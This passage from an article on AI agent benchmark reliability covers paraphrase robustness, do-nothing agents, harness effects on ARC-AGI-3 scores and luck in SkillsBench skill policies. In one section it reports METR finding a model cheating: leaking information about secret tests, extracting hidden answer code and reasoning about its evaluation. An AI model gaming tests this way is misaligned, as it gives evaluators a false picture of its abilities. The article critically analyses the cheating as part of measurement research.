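- They changed the format of the tools and their output, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions.

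Most models lost little accuracy from the faults or the new formats. Paraphrases lowered accuracy more, by amounts that varied widely between models. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models coped well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a τ-bench request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions, however a customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different search.

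Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. The cap makes agents look slightly more fragile than they are. Suppose an agent solves each of 26 tasks 70% of the time and a paraphrase has no effect. With five runs under each condition, chance alone will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it. Since the cap lowers only the ratios above 1, the average comes out at about 0.97. This shortfall of 0.03 could explain a small measured loss but not a large one.

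The effects of a disturbed environment can also outlast the disturbance, because some agents write down lessons from completed tasks and reuse them later. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents learn the wrong lessons from messy experience. One condition added clutter, such as near-duplicate records and extra pages, to what the agent searched. A second let the agent work undisturbed but deleted about a quarter of the text from the record it learned from. A third paired the results of some attempts with the records of other attempts. A fourth added irrelevant or misleading remarks to the instructions.

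They then froze the lessons and tested the agents on new, undisturbed tasks, so that any loss had to come from what the agents had learned. Lessons from clean experience raised average scores by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the learning method. Lessons from disturbed experience produced only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain. The extra search material did the most harm. The losses are only a few points, but a test that disturbs only the final task would miss them.

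### Passing without doing the task

The easiest way to check a test of agents is to run an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, airline policy forbids some of the changes that customers ask for. If the agent should refuse and the customer doesn't need to be told any particular fact, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that sent a blank reply would pass.

Suppose that 15 of 50 tasks are like this. The do-nothing agent scores 30%, so a real agent that scores 35% does only five points better than one that does nothing. Repeated runs won't expose the problem, because the do-nothing agent passes the same 15 tasks every time. Its pass^8 is also 30%, higher than that of many agents that attempt the tasks. The evaluator can list those tasks separately, or change the program so that it also checks what the agent told the customer.

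Running a do-nothing agent can't reveal every gap in the checking program. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it processed a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which their policy requires. Finding such cases requires reading the record of what the agent did.

The problem is more serious when a model looks for the gaps itself. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

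METR summarises performance as a 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depends almost entirely on how the cheating is scored:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
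| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loopholes had been closed. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives the model credit for finding a loophole instead of doing the task. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

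If METR caught all the cheating, the figure for honest work should be between 11.3 hours and the highest estimate. Any cheating it missed counts as success under all three treatments, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. To settle this, an evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the model again, since more runs of the same tasks would not be enough.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

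### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model. It supplies the model's inputs, carries out the model's actions, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can access. Changing the harness is a distribution shift because the model receives different inputs for the same task.

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the same day (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider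 Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six settings, but picking the best setting explains very little of the gap between them. The model scored 36 to 81 points higher with the Provider Adapter at every level of effort. Those runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 without it.

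The Standard result can be read as showing a real weakness. ARC Prize says this harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with its own notes. The harness also allows direct comparisons between companies because every model gets the same interface.

OpenAI had argued for the opposite reading two months earlier, when it attributed an older model's low score mostly to the test harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When reasoning was kept and old material was summarised, as in OpenAI's own products, the model's score on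 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its settings contain no knowledge of the games. That matters because a harness can be tailored to the test. The Decoder reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet makes the same distinction, rejecting harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

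The two readings mostly address different questions. GPT-6 Astra can clearly work out these games, since it solved almost all of them with general-purpose memory features, and the higher score is the relevant one for anyone who plans to use it with those features. The 62.7% score shows that it does much worse when it has to decide for itself what to write down. But a shared harness isn't necessarily fair to every model, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning.

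Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### Lucky runs credited to a policy

With so few runs per task, luck can also make a useless policy look effective. SkillsBench measures how much coding agents benefit from "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open when needed. It reported that skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points but lowered the pass rate on 13 of 87 tasks. Other researchers have therefore proposed leaving skills out where the agent does well without them.

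Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked this idea on 7,554 recorded runs. They grouped the runs into 1,421 pairs of one agent setup and one task, each having up to three runs with the skill and up to three without. The simplest policy they tested loads a skill only if the agent's average score without it is below 0.8.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing a task with or without the skill. Without the skill, it will pass three runs in a row 34% of the time (0.7³). When it does, the policy leaves the skill out, and an evaluator who scores that decision on the same three runs records 100%, though the agent's real chance is still 70%. On average, this adds about 10 percentage points (0.34 × 30) to the policy's apparent score, all of it luck because the skill makes no difference. The same selection effect makes a model look bad on items chosen because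 it once failed them.

To see how much luck contributed, Zhang and Long randomly shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" within each pair, which removes any real effect of the skill. They also scored the policies on runs that weren't used to make the decisions. The table gives each policy's gain over always loading the skill, in percentage points. The two prediction models are random forests, which combine many decision trees.

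| Policy | Same runs | Shuffled labels | Held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load if the score without the skill is below 0.8 | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| Prediction model, largest expected gain | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 |
| Prediction model, avoids likely losses | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 |
| Whichever condition scored higher | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 |

Every policy seemed to work better on shuffled data, where it could not help, than on the real data. This is probably because real skills usually help, so leaving one out lowers performance, which offsets part of the lucky gain. After shuffling, leaving a skill out does no harm. On held-out runs, no policy had a significant benefit, and always choosing the higher-scoring condition did significantly worse than always loading the skill.

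Most of the apparent harm from skills could also be luck. Scores fell in 169 of the 1,421 pairs, but if skills had no effect, chance would produce about 328 falls. Of the 83 tasks with enough data, 26 improved significantly and none got significantly worse. In the pairs that Zhang and Long picked for their apparent losses, the average loss was 56 points on the runs used to pick them and 10 points on held-out runs. That remaining loss is statistically significant, so some skills may do harm, though a server fault that spoiled several runs in one condition could also explain it.

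Some of the gain from skills is also doubtful. In one task, the agent has to calculate the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary to within 0.01 km. Three ways of measuring it gave 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km for the same earthquake, and the grader accepted only the middle figure. The skill specifies the map projection that produces this figure, but the task description does not. Scores on this task and two others with similar gaps rose by an average of 75 points with skills. These three tasks make up 4% of the pairs but account for 18% of the total gain. Nobody has rerun them with the missing rules added to the description.

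Some of the runs meant to test agents without skills also had problems. The benchmark's maintainers examined six of these runs, all using the same harness, and found that four had given the agent a list of 48 built-in skills.

Zhang and Long's results don't show that skills are harmless. By their rough calculation, three runs per condition across 18 agent setups would reliably detect a loss on a single task only if it exceeded about 24 points. Ten runs per condition would lower that threshold to about 13 points.
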